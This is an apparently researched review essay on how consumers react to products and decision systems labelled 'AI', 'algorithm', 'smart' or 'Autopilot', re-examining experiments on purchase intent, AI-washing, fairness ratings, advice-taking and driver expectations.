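*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compares companies that used an AI to keep them in line with moral rules with companies that used a person. In one experiment with 396 participants, using an AI instead of a person raised purchase intention from 4.64 to 5.14 for products with little moral risk (d = 0.42) and from 4.48 to 4.86 for products with more obvious moral risk. The gain did not differ detectably between the two kinds of product (p = .63). Perhaps people think a machine is harder to bribe or persuade. But the experiment compared the AI with a human, and the AI supervised the company rather than running inside the product, so a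 television maker can't conclude much from the result.

*Creative destruction* (2026) measured how much people would pay for games designed by AI and by humans. Consumers were willing to pay more for the AI-designed games, even when the researchers disclosed how much humans had been involved. This premium did not differ significantly across the experiment's three groups (p = 0.87). The technology effect was therefore positive, and any labelling effect was too small to detect. Unlike the television buyers, who had only a description, these consumers had particular games to evaluate.

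A label can also raise people's expectations of a system without making it work better. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), calling a system "AI-assisted" made people expect to perform better with it.

The findings on food and clothing are less favorable to AI. According to the review of earlier research in *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building*, consumers generally expect AI to make food safer, but they also prefer natural and handmade products to machine-made ones and often think that AI-made products lack warmth. These objections concern how a product is made, so people might also object to a machine-made product whose label never mentioned AI. *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion* found that disclosing AI's role in designing clothes in the style of the Tujia, an ethnic minority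 in China, lowered ratings of the clothes' beauty, usefulness, authenticity and cultural identity. Authenticity is a large part of what such clothes offer, so people are probably more likely to object to AI in their design than in that of most other products.

The Tujia result is also evidence against the idea that Americans simply dislike AI products and Chinese consumers like them. *The influence of perceived design source (AI vs. human)*, another study of Chinese consumers, argues that an AI design can make a product seem modern and that its novelty can make people more willing to buy. But it cites about as many negative effects as positive ones from earlier research. YouGov's survey of 17 markets found that stated attitudes vary a great deal between countries, but in these experiments the kind of product and the alternative on offer seem to matter at least as much as the country.

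The television result may also depend on when people were asked. Jennifer Kent of the market research firm Parks Associates told Captain that products with AI features "tested very, very well" before the recent wave of generative AI. People may now be reacting to a few years of heavy advertising, and that reaction could fade or grow.

### When customers find out that the claim was false

Participants in most of these experiments had no reason to doubt the label. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, studied what happens when customers discover that a company falsely claimed to use AI or falsely denied using it. They asked 401 Americans to imagine shopping for health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL. Half read that PWXL claimed to use AI in its services, and half read that it claimed not to. Everyone then read that they had fallen ill a few months later and that PWXL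 had covered most of the cost, but less than they expected. Finally, some learned that the company had used AI to calculate their coverage, and the others learned that it had not.

This gives four groups of about 100 people. They rated their attitude to the company, their likelihood of renewing the policy and their sense of betrayal, all from 1 to 7:

| What PWXL claimed | What PWXL did | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing | Betrayal |
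|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that falsely denying the use of AI does a company serious harm, while falsely boasting of it does none. They compare each lying company with a truthful one that made the same claim. Attitudes were much lower for the false denial (2.12 versus 3.39, d = 0.97) but barely differed for the false boast (2.44 versus 2.49, d = −0.04). They suggest that customers forgive exaggerated AI claims because they are so used to them, but suspect a company that hides its AI of something worse.

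Their comparison has the same flaw as the journalist's comparison of the two weather apps, because two things change at once. The company that falsely denied using AI both lied and let AI calculate the coverage, while the honest one did neither. The false boast of using AI also combines a lie with a change in whether AI was used, but these may have opposite effects. Customers could resent the lie and be relieved that no AI had handled their claim, and the two reactions would cancel out.

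The table also allows comparisons between companies that made the same use of AI but different claims about it. Among companies that did not use AI, falsely claiming to use it lowered attitude from 3.39 to 2.44 (d of about 0.7) and lowered the likelihood of renewing by 0.84 points. Among companies that did use AI, denying it lowered attitude from 2.49 to 2.12 (d of about 0.3) and hardly changed the likelihood of renewing. In these comparisons, falsely claiming to use AI seems to do more harm than falsely denying it, which is the reverse of the published conclusion.

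Honesty about AI didn't help much either. The company that truthfully said it used AI scored 0.9 points lower on attitude than the one that truthfully said it didn't. The honest company without AI stands out in the table, and the other three are fairly close together. People may have objected to any sign of AI in a decision about their medical bills, whether it came from the company's claim or its conduct.

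Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla attribute the harm of false denial to feelings of betrayal, again using mediation analysis. They measured betrayal by asking people whether they felt cheated, betrayed or lied to, and whether the company meant to take advantage of them. The company that truthfully disclosed its AI still scored 5.06 on this scale, so the scale probably also measured anger about the coverage or about the AI.

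The insurer also disappointed every participant, so most of the scores were already near the bottom of the scale and a lie could not lower them much further. Someone who discovers that a vacuum cleaner that works well contains no AI may not care. The experiment also did not include a company that said nothing about AI, or one that called its system "high-tech", the wording Gursoy and colleagues recommend to hotels. That wording is less deceptive than PWXL's flat denial, but a guest who later learns that the high-tech concierge was a chatbot might still feel misled.

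## One decision system called an algorithm, a statistical model or AI

The television experiment compared "AI" with "new technology", a phrase that makes a product sound good without saying what it is. Langer and colleagues ran a tighter test of the word by giving different people different terms that could all plausibly describe the same decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence".

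They were more worried about research than about sales. Psychologists studying reactions to automated decisions had described the systems to participants in many ways, usually without explaining their choice of words. One paper on medical AI by Longoni and colleagues used "a computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" and a computer "capable of artificial intelligence". If people respond differently to these terms, two experiments that differ only in wording can appear to show different attitudes.

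Langer and colleagues recruited people online, more than three-quarters of them in Britain, and registered their questions and analysis plans before collecting data. They published the first version of their paper in 2021, so everyone answered before ChatGPT was released.

### Ten terms and no other information

In the first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, which makes about 40 people per term. They read nothing about what the system did or how well it worked. They rated it from 1 to 5 by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about six properties. For human-likeness, for example, the statements were about whether it has intentions, beliefs and free will. For competence, they were about whether it has great capabilities and can adapt to changing situations. These are the average ratings for four of the properties:

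| Term | Familiarity | Complexity | Human-likeness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.76 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.26 | 3.66 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer | 4.34 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.51 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Decision support system | 2.55 | 3.24 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Machine learning | 2.79 | 3.79 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
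| Robot | 2.54 | 3.82 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.68 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Technical system | 3.54 | 3.60 | 1.74 | 3.88 |

People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system", "computer" and "decision support system". They also rated it as more human-like than every other term except "decision support system", but its score was 2.39, below the midpoint of 3, so on average they disagreed that AI has a mind of its own. They rated it as more competent than five of the other terms, including "machine learning", the technique behind most modern AI, which scored 0.32 points lower (d of about 0.6). But they did not rate it as more competent than "computer" or "computer program".

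Langer and colleagues think companies may like the term "AI" because it suggests complexity and great potential. They also suspect that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted less attention if they had been about trustworthy computer programs.

Differences between the terms accounted for 44% of the variance in familiarity, 36% in tangibility (how clearly people could picture the thing) and 18% in competence. If people's ratings had depended only on the term they saw, these figures would have been 100%. The highest figures are weaker evidence about wording than they seem, because the list includes "computer", an object that nearly everyone uses. A computer and a sophisticated statistical model are different things, so finding the computer more familiar is not a reaction to wording. The first study didn't apply the terms to a particular system,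 so it measured what the words mean to people. People may apply the same meanings to a product, but this study doesn't show that changing a product's label changes how they rate it.

The same people then judged how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, on a scale where 3 means equally well. The term used for the system made no detectable difference. Ratings for every other term were within 0.14 points of those for "AI", with a margin of error of about 0.27, so a small effect is still possible. Ratings varied far more by task, and regression estimates for people who saw the term "AI" ranged from about 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness to 3.8 for predicting the weather.

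Langer and colleagues suggest that the terms changed ratings of competence but not these ratings because people comparing a system with a human may think of every system as "not a human". That may be right, but two of the six competence statements also mention humans, and the terms still changed the competence scores. Naming the task may matter more, because people already have some idea of how well computers do a task such as predicting the weather and don't have to rely on the term. The analysis also averaged each term over all 13 tasks, so it would have missed a term that sounded better for some tasks and worse for others.

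### Six systems and a manager in two workplaces

The second study used the terms in two stories. In one, a system assigns factory workers to check parts of the machinery, using data on how often different parts have broken down. In the other, it evaluates employees at a customer service centre by analysing the content and tone of their calls. Both stories are about a worker called Chris, and participants first read that the system decides "autonomously without human intervention".

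To choose the terms, Langer and colleagues used a language model to group the original ten by similarity of meaning. They took one term from each of the four groups and added "algorithm" and "robot". Some participants read about a human manager instead. With seven decision-makers and two stories, the 622 participants fell into 14 groups of 40 to 48. They rated how fair the decision was for Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the task well, both from 1 to 7:

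| Decision-maker | Fairness, call centre | Fairness, factory | Trust, call centre | Trust, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

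People were happy for any of the six systems to plan maintenance but unhappy for them to judge how Chris talks to customers. They rated "AI" 5.62 for fairness in the factory story and 3.00 in the call centre story, a much larger gap than between any two terms within either story.

In the call centre, however, people rated the system 1.05 points higher for fairness (d of about 0.7) and 1.19 points higher for trust (d of about 1) when it was called a "statistical model" rather than "AI". Calling it an "algorithm" rather than "AI" raised fairness ratings by 0.74 points and trust ratings by 0.58 (both d just under 0.5). People also trusted it more when it was called a "robot" than when it was called "AI", though the difference was only just significant.

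These ratings roughly separate people's reaction to a machine from their reaction to the term. For fairness in the call centre, "AI" scored 2.80 points below the manager and "statistical model", the most favourable name, scored 1.75 below. Changing the term therefore closed a little over a third of the gap, so most of the objection was apparently to a machine judging Chris at all. The separation is rough because people may imagine different systems when they read different terms. They might, for instance, expect a statistical model to score calls on a few measured features, but think an AI could do almost anything. In that case, part of the third comes from what people infer about the system, not from dislike of the word "AI".

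Langer and colleagues' regression shows better fairness and trust ratings for "algorithm" and "statistical model" in the call centre, not "overall" as they write. It includes interactions between term and task, with the call centre as the reference task, so the main coefficient for each term is its effect in the call centre alone. In the factory, "algorithm" scored only 0.11 points above "AI" for fairness and 0.21 points below it for trust. Averaged over the two stories, its advantage over "AI" in trust is about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

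The evidence is also stronger for "statistical model" than for "algorithm". Langer and colleagues compared five terms with "AI" on three outcomes, and a few of these 15 comparisons may look significant by chance. The call-centre results for "statistical model" would still be significant after a strict correction for this, but those for "algorithm" would not.

The third outcome was procedural justice, or how fair the decision process was. Participants answered seven questions about it on a scale from 1 to 5, and the term made no significant difference. In the call centre, the averages for the six systems ranged only from 2.22 to 2.36. Langer and colleagues suggest that a term might raise the scores on some questions and lower them on others, so that the differences cancel out. A simpler explanation is that several of the questions were about whether Chris could express his views, influence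 the decision or appeal against it, and nothing in the stories suggests that he could, whatever the system is called.

### Why "statistical model" went from best to worst

Of the six systems, "statistical model" had the highest fairness and trust ratings in the call centre and the lowest in the factory. The drop relative to "AI" was statistically significant for both ratings.

Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect machines to handle tasks like maintenance planning, so they don't think much about what kind of machine it is. A machine that grades an employee's phone calls is more surprising, so people look for clues about whether this is acceptable, and the term used for the machine is one of the few they have. This could explain why the terms differed more in the call centre, where fairness ranged from 3.00 to 4.05, than in the factory, where it ranged from 5.56 to 5.91.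 It doesn't explain why the order of the terms changed.

The competence ratings from the first study suggest a reason. In the factory, the order in which people trusted the systems roughly matched how competent the terms had sounded (rank correlation 0.89), with "computer program" first on both lists and "statistical model" last. In the call centre, the trust order was nearly the reverse of the competence order (−0.77), with "statistical model" trusted most and "computer program" and "AI" least. People may want the most capable machine to look after equipment but feel safer when a more limited one judges a person. A statistical model sounds as if it counts things that someone could check, while an AI might seem to form its own opinion of Chris.

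This pattern may be due to chance, since it rests on six terms and two separate samples. It also doesn't fit well with what people say about such systems. In an earlier experiment with the same call-centre story, most participants thought the evaluation unfair because algorithms can't judge tone of voice or human interaction. If that were the only objection, "AI" should have done better than "statistical model", because people in the first study thought it more competent and more human-like, but it did worst.

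### The choice of term and a failed replication

Both stories come from that earlier experiment, Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). In September 2016, Lee asked 228 Americans to rate a decision made by either a manager or an "algorithm" in one of four workplaces. For hiring and evaluating people, which Lee classed as requiring human skills, participants rated the algorithm as much less fair and trustworthy than the manager. In the call centre, the manager scored 6.11 for fairness and the algorithm 3.39. For scheduling shifts and assigning factory work, which Lee classed as mechanical, the ratings did not differ significantly. In the factory, average trust was 5.33 for the manager and 5.52 for the algorithm.

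Langer and colleagues included the manager to check whether these results held under each term. The results held in the call centre, where all six systems scored significantly below the manager for both fairness and trust. In the factory, the fairness result also held for every term.

For trust in the factory, however, whether Lee's result was replicated depended on the term. "Computer program" and "robot" reproduced it, scoring 0.10 and 0.24 points below the manager, differences that were not significant. The other four terms scored significantly lower than the manager: "AI" by 0.44 points, "automated system" by 0.52, "algorithm" by 0.65 and "statistical model" by 0.78.

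Sorting the terms into successes and failures exaggerates how different they are. "Computer program" and "AI" fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance, but the 0.34-point difference between them is not significant. The 0.68-point difference between "computer program" and "statistical model" is significant, so the term did have some effect. With a few dozen people per group, a modest change in wording can easily move a replication across the threshold, and luck can also do so.

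Langer and colleagues did not replicate Lee's trust result even when they used Lee's own term, "algorithm", so the choice of term cannot explain why the two experiments disagree. Lee's participants trusted the algorithm slightly more than the manager (by 0.19 points), while Langer and colleagues' participants trusted it 0.65 points less. If the two samples had come from the same population and read the same text, a gap this large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred attempts.

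Participants in the two studies read slightly different texts. Lee's participants first saw a definition of algorithms as "processes or sets of rules that a computer follows", which Langer and colleagues left out. A system that follows rules may sound dependable for planning maintenance. One of Lee's participants explained a fairness rating for the factory in words close to the definition, writing that the algorithm was "merely following a set of instructions" and had no bias. If the definition caused the difference in ratings, one sentence of explanation had as much effect as the choice of term. But Lee's participants also lived in another country and answered several years earlier, and either could explain the difference.

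Langer and colleagues suspect that terminology contributed to another disagreement between studies. Lee found that people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues found that people preferred an "AI technology" to a human for deciding on university applicants. In the call centre, though, people preferred "algorithm" to "AI", which is the opposite of the preference that would explain the disagreement. Langer and colleagues conclude that no term always gets better ratings. The two studies may also differ because people feel differently about university admissions than about hiring.

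They advise researchers to choose the term deliberately and report which one they used. This takes little effort, and anyone comparing experiments on "AI" needs to know the term. They also expect terms to matter less when people learn something specific about a system, such as that its predictions were accurate in 95% of tests, but they did not test this. They do not claim that terminology influences results especially strongly.

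### How far people follow relabelled advice

The people in these experiments gave opinions about systems they never used. As a next step, Langer and colleagues proposed giving people recommendations from a real system, describing it as AI or as a statistical model, and recording how much they relied on it. *AI Washing* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2023) reports two online experiments along these lines. They kept the advice the same and changed the adviser's label, which described an algorithm in some cases and a person in others.

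The 120 participants had to estimate numbers, with an incentive to take the task seriously. Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes these experiments, describes how researchers usually measure advice-taking. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the size of the change as a proportion of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

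weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone's first estimate is 40, an adviser labelled "statistical model" suggests 50, and the person's final estimate is 42. The weight of advice is |42 − 40| / |50 − 40| = 0.2, so the person moved a fifth of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means moving halfway, and 1 means adopting it completely. If the same person had moved to 45 when the adviser was labelled "artificial intelligence", the weight would have been 0.5, and the labelling effect for that person 0.3.

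This measure is more informative than a rating of trust because it is based on behaviour, but it can be hard to interpret. A participant who overshoots and answers 53 gets a weight of 1.3, which researchers usually cap at 1. Because the formula uses absolute values, someone who moves from 40 to 38 gets 0.2, despite having moved away from the advice. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined, however much the person trusts the adviser. A high weight also doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. If the correct answer was 41, the participant who went to 42 did much better than one who adopted the adviser's 50.

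Leffrang and Mueller found that people followed human advisers more when the label suggested greater expertise, although the advice was identical. Participants also said they perceived algorithms differently depending on the label, but the label had no detectable effect on how much they followed the algorithms' advice.

The result for human advisers makes the result for algorithms more credible, because it shows that the task could detect a labelling effect. The within-subjects design should also have made an effect easier to find, and demand effects were more likely to create a difference than to hide one. But 120 people is a small sample for two experiments, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

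Perhaps the label changed participants' opinion of the algorithm but not how they used it because they had more to go on than Chris's story offers. They had made their own estimate, so they could see whether the advice was plausible, and they had a reason to get the answer right. Leffrang adds that the interfaces in the dissertation's experiments also displayed information such as average prediction errors, which may have influenced people's responses. This fits the expectation that terms matter less once people know something specific about a system. It also suggests that relabeling a simple statistical model as AI may change what customers say about it without persuading them to rely on it.

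The label on the human adviser also affected whether people favoured the algorithms. Favouring human judgment over an algorithm's is called algorithm aversion, and the opposite is called algorithm appreciation. According to Leffrang, participants showed algorithm appreciation when the alternative was advice from students, but not when it was advice from experts. The algorithms were the same in both comparisons, yet someone who ran only the one with students could have concluded that people like taking advice from algorithms.

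### Does "learning" tell people something?

Labelling an algorithm as "learning" did lead people to use it more than when it had no label. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five incentivised studies in which 1,167 people did a financial or healthcare task. Participants could either choose to use an algorithm or take up its advice. Once the accuracy of the advice improved past a certain threshold, people increased their use of the labelled algorithm more than their use of the unlabelled one.

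This is consistent with the finding that relabelling algorithms made no difference, because the labels conveyed different kinds of information. "Artificial intelligence" and "statistical model" name kinds of system, and can both accurately describe the same one. Chacon and colleagues use "learning" to mean that an algorithm's predictions become more precise over time. That is a claim about performance, and it is reasonable to take it into account, since an algorithm that has made a mistake is more likely to do well next time if it is improving.

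The accuracy result supports the idea that people treated the label as information. People have more reason to expect good predictions to continue when the algorithm learns, because the predictions look like progress, whereas several good predictions from an ordinary algorithm might be luck. If people had merely liked the sound of "learning", the label would probably have helped about as much at every level of accuracy.

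Other evidence also suggests that improvement matters more than the word "learning". Leffrang describes an earlier experiment with a call-centre scenario, in which people were averse to the algorithm at first if they did not know how good the adviser was. Those who saw it improve consistently came to prefer it. In the first study by Langer and colleagues, "machine learning" scored 3.69 for competence, slightly below "algorithm" at 3.74. Competence ratings aren't the same as use, but these show no sign that the word by itself impresses people.

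A direct test would need more groups of participants. One group could read a plain sentence, such as "this system's predictions get more accurate as it receives more data", with no label. If they used the algorithm as much as people who saw the "learning" label, the information would be enough to explain the effect. Other groups could see the algorithm's full record of accuracy, with or without the label. If the label made no difference to people who could already see the improvement, that would also suggest that it increases use because it gives people this information. If the label still increased use, part of its effect would need another explanation, perhaps that people expect the algorithm to keep improving.

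The studies also differed in other ways that could explain their results. Chacon and colleagues compared a label with no label and had almost ten times as many participants as Leffrang and Mueller, so they could detect smaller effects. Both groups in the Chacon study knew they were dealing with an algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether adding "AI" would increase use. A vaguer word such as "smart" promises no particular improvement, so it would give people less reason to change their behaviour. The "learning" label also helps people only if it is true. On an algorithm that never improves, it would encourage them to keep following bad advice because they expect it to get better.

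## "Smart", "Autopilot" and other words that suggest intelligence

Companies can suggest that a product is intelligent without calling it "AI". A speaker can be "smart", and a car that keeps itself in its lane can have "Autopilot". If people reacted to all these words as they react to "AI", they would probably be objecting to the idea of a machine that thinks. If they like "smart" but dislike "AI", they more likely object to AI in particular, or to the term.

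Few experiments isolate the word "smart". A good one would describe the same vacuum cleaner as "smart" to one group, as "AI-powered" to another and as neither to a third. Smale, Fox and Fox (2024) came close by comparing products labelled "smart" with ones labelled "AI-enabled". People were more receptive to the "smart" products because the AI label made them anxious, according to Sundar, Russell-Rose and colleagues (2024) in *The AI Interface*, their editorial for the journal issue containing the study. Sundar and colleagues don't report the size of the preference or the number of participants. If Smale and colleagues measured anxiety rather than manipulating it, their explanation has the usual weakness of mediation analysis.

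The preference for "smart" over "AI" also doesn't show that "smart" is better than no label. The television experiment can't show whether it is, because Washington State University describes both groups' televisions as smart.

Other research on smart products varies what the product does. In experiments described in the University of St.Gallen's *Gauging consumer preferences regarding algorithm-controlled products* (2023), people preferred products with highly adaptive algorithms to products with pre-programmed ones. They were responding to a described capability, so the result doesn't show how the word "smart" would affect ratings of a vacuum cleaner that doesn't learn.

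### Feelings about "bot", "smart device" and "artificial intelligence"

The most direct numbers on "smart" come from a study of bare words. Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked Americans recruited online to rate 25 technology terms and analysed the answers of 59 of them. People rated each term from −4 to 4 for goodness (from "bad, awful" to "good, nice") and for power. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how often the thing acts on its own or seems to act intentionally, which the researchers averaged into a score for agency, and how often they hear the term. These are the averages for seven of the terms:

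| Term | Goodness | Power | Agency | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | −0.38 | 1.10 | 2.35 | 2.84 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1.13 | 1.41 | 2.56 | 2.95 |
| Software program | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 2.78 |
| Device | 1.24 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 2.96 |
| Smart device | 1.88 | 1.34 | 1.75 | 3.19 |
| Robot | 1.27 | 1.48 | 2.09 | 2.79 |
| Autonomous robot | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.80 | 1.78 |

Adding "smart" to "device" raised ratings of its goodness by 0.64 points (d of about 0.4) and its power by 0.95 (d of about 0.5). Adding "autonomous" to "robot" lowered goodness ratings by 0.28. So people in 2020 didn't seem to dislike every word that suggests a machine is intelligent. But "device" covers doorbells and dental drills, while "smart device" probably makes people think of their phones, so people may have been rating different objects.

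"Bot" was the only one of the 25 terms studied by Shank and colleagues with a negative average rating for goodness. It scored 1.84 points below "software program" (d of about 1), although a company could use either term for the same chat system. People also disagreed more about the goodness of "bot" than of any other term, so its average of roughly zero combines people who like bots with people who dislike them.

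"Artificial intelligence" scored only 0.34 points below "software program" for goodness (d of about 0.2), a gap that could easily be chance with 59 people. The differences in power and agency were larger. People apparently thought of AI as about as nice as ordinary software, but more powerful and more likely to act on its own. These ratings predate ChatGPT, and "artificial intelligence" might score lower today.

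Shank and colleagues predicted that people would like advanced technologies less because they are less familiar. Across the 25 terms, the more familiar ones did get higher ratings for goodness (a correlation of 0.52), but unfamiliarity can't explain the result for "bot", which people said they heard slightly more often than "software program". Terms that scored higher for agency got lower ratings for goodness (−0.55), which fits the results for "bot" and "autonomous robot" better. It may also explain why "smart" is relatively safe for sellers, since a smart device scored much lower for agency than an AI and may sound more like something that does what its owner wants.

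### What drivers expect from "Autopilot"

Names matter more for driver-assistance systems, because a driver who misjudges one can crash. Researchers have studied Level 2 systems the most, using the scale set by the engineering body SAE. A Level 2 system controls the car's speed and lane position at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, surveyed 1,003 American drivers in 2018 (AASHTO Journal, *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*). Of these, 40% expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves. The subtitle of AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) attributes this mistake to the names. But there is no comparison figure for systems with plainer names, and perhaps 40% would also have expected a system called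 "lane and speed control" to drive the car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did compare names in a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, also from 2018, which Teoh (2020) reports in *What's in a name?*. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names, chosen at random, without giving a car brand or description. About 800 people answered for each name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", against 33% or fewer for each other name. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* gives 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist".

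If these were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between "Autopilot" and "ProPilot Assist" would run from about 10 to 20 percentage points. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of respondents who thought each of the other behaviours in the survey was safe, including reading a book and texting. For napping, the share was 6%, compared with 3% for the other systems. Teoh found less variation among the other four names.

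This is good evidence that people expect different things from different names. The names were assigned at random, so differences between Tesla buyers and other people don't explain the result. But many drivers in 2018 must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's system, even though the interviewers didn't mention it. Some of the 48% may have been thinking of news reports or videos of Teslas rather than the meaning of the word. An invented name would avoid this problem. The survey also had no unlabelled condition, so it can't show whether "Autopilot" raises expectations above the usual level or "Assist" lowers them.

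The names also misled people about which systems allowed hands-free driving. Of the five, only Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel without getting a warning, and it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet at most a third of people thought that going hands-free with "Super Cruise" was safe, while nearly half thought so for "Autopilot", which Tesla described in its manual as a "hands-on feature".

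Experience seems to change the ranking. A later IIHS survey of owners, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, found that Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that something unsafe with the system off was safe with it on, and ProPILOT users the least likely. IIHS thinks the names play some part, but also points to the systems' design, their television commercials and differences among the cars' owners. Any of these could outweigh the name once someone has driven the car for a few months.

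Tesla drivers have died in crashes with Autopilot engaged. In a March 2019 crash in Florida, a Model 3 went under a tractor-trailer, and a preliminary federal investigation found that the system had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Nobody can tell from such a case whether the driver would have behaved differently if Tesla had given the system another name.

### One car, two names and two sets of instructions

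For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used a Level 2 system. They hid the logos on a Cadillac with Super Cruise so that the drivers would not know the system's real name. Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" and half about one called "DriveAssist". Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode along for a demonstration. Everyone then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them, and answered another questionnaire.

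| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, near the start of the drive | 81% of the time | 61% of the time |
| Hands away from the wheel, all sampled stretches | 88% of the time | 77% of the time |
| Feet away from the pedals, all sampled stretches | 70% of the time | 54% of the time |
| After the drive, did not know that the system can't respond to cars beside it | 56% of people | 16% of people |
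| Thought that the name oversells the system | 42% of people | 11% of people |

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in all eight scenarios that involved avoiding a collision, such as when a deer walks towards the road. It was also more confident in seven of the 18 scenarios about ordinary control of the car, and more willing to eat, talk on the phone or drive faster than usual. Differences this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 45 people per group.

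The groups differed in more than the name, however. The AutonoDrive booklet had a photograph of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the driver in the DriveAssist booklet had her hands in her lap, near the wheel. The AutonoDrive narrator sounded energetic but read the section on the system's limitations quickly and in a flat voice. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher dramatically lifted his hands from the wheel and vouched for the system.

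Both groups received the same safety facts but didn't learn them equally well. For example, 96% of the DriveAssist group knew that the system needs visible lane lines, compared with 76% of the AutonoDrive group. A narrator who hurries through the limitations could easily cause that gap, even if the name had no effect. Singer and Jenness also describe a German driving-simulator study by Körber and colleagues, in which changing only the introductory materials affected how long people looked away from the road and how quickly they took back control.

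Singer and Jenness therefore say they can't determine how much the name influenced people. They suggest that branding can affect even drivers who recognise it as misleading, because many people in the AutonoDrive group thought the name oversold the system, yet the group still overestimated what the system could do. But the people who thought the name was misleading may not be the ones who overestimated the system. To isolate the name's effect, researchers would need two more groups, one that learned about "AutonoDrive" from the cautious materials and one that learned about "DriveAssist" from the enthusiastic ones.

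The evidence on reaction times is weaker than a summary of the study suggests. Near the halfway point, the system handed control back without warning. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which paid for the research, writes in a fact sheet with the same title as the full study that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to take at least five seconds to respond (23% versus 6%, or about ten drivers in total). Singer and Jenness had chosen a four-second cut-off, and by that standard the two groups did not differ significantly (p = .22). The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, so nobody knows how long they would have waited without being told.

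### Descriptions that make a system sound human

Two large experiments found little sign that saying software "thinks", "knows" or "decides" makes people trust it too much. Some critics of AI marketing argue that it does, and they worry more about this language than about product names.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and described each product once in human-like terms and once in plain terms. The 954 participants saw the human-like description of one product from each pair and the plain description of the other, with the product that got the human-like description chosen at random. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

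On the question about their own use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. If every choice is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the human-like share is about 49.6% to 52.4%, so any overall preference was tiny. Results varied by product. People favoured personal assistants with human-like descriptions in both rounds of the study, even though the kind of human-like wording changed between rounds. They favoured drones with plain descriptions in the first round but not in the second. With 32 such comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance.

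The design may have hidden some of the effect of the wording, because the products themselves gave people strong reasons to choose one over the other. One participant picked a recommendation app because it dealt with hobbies rather than money. Others disliked both products and chose the one they disliked less.

Some of the plain descriptions also removed the term "AI", which complicates any test of that term. The email assistant Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. A participant who read the second version wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI". Another chose a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", although only the description had changed. These participants inferred from the wording that the technology was different, so the two versions did not give readers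 the same information.

The term "artificial intelligence" doesn't seem to have put people off Cameron. In the first round, 81 people chose Cameron for their own use when its description mentioned AI, compared with 61 when it mentioned pattern matching. The difference could be due to chance, or to other changes in the descriptions of Cameron and the rival product.

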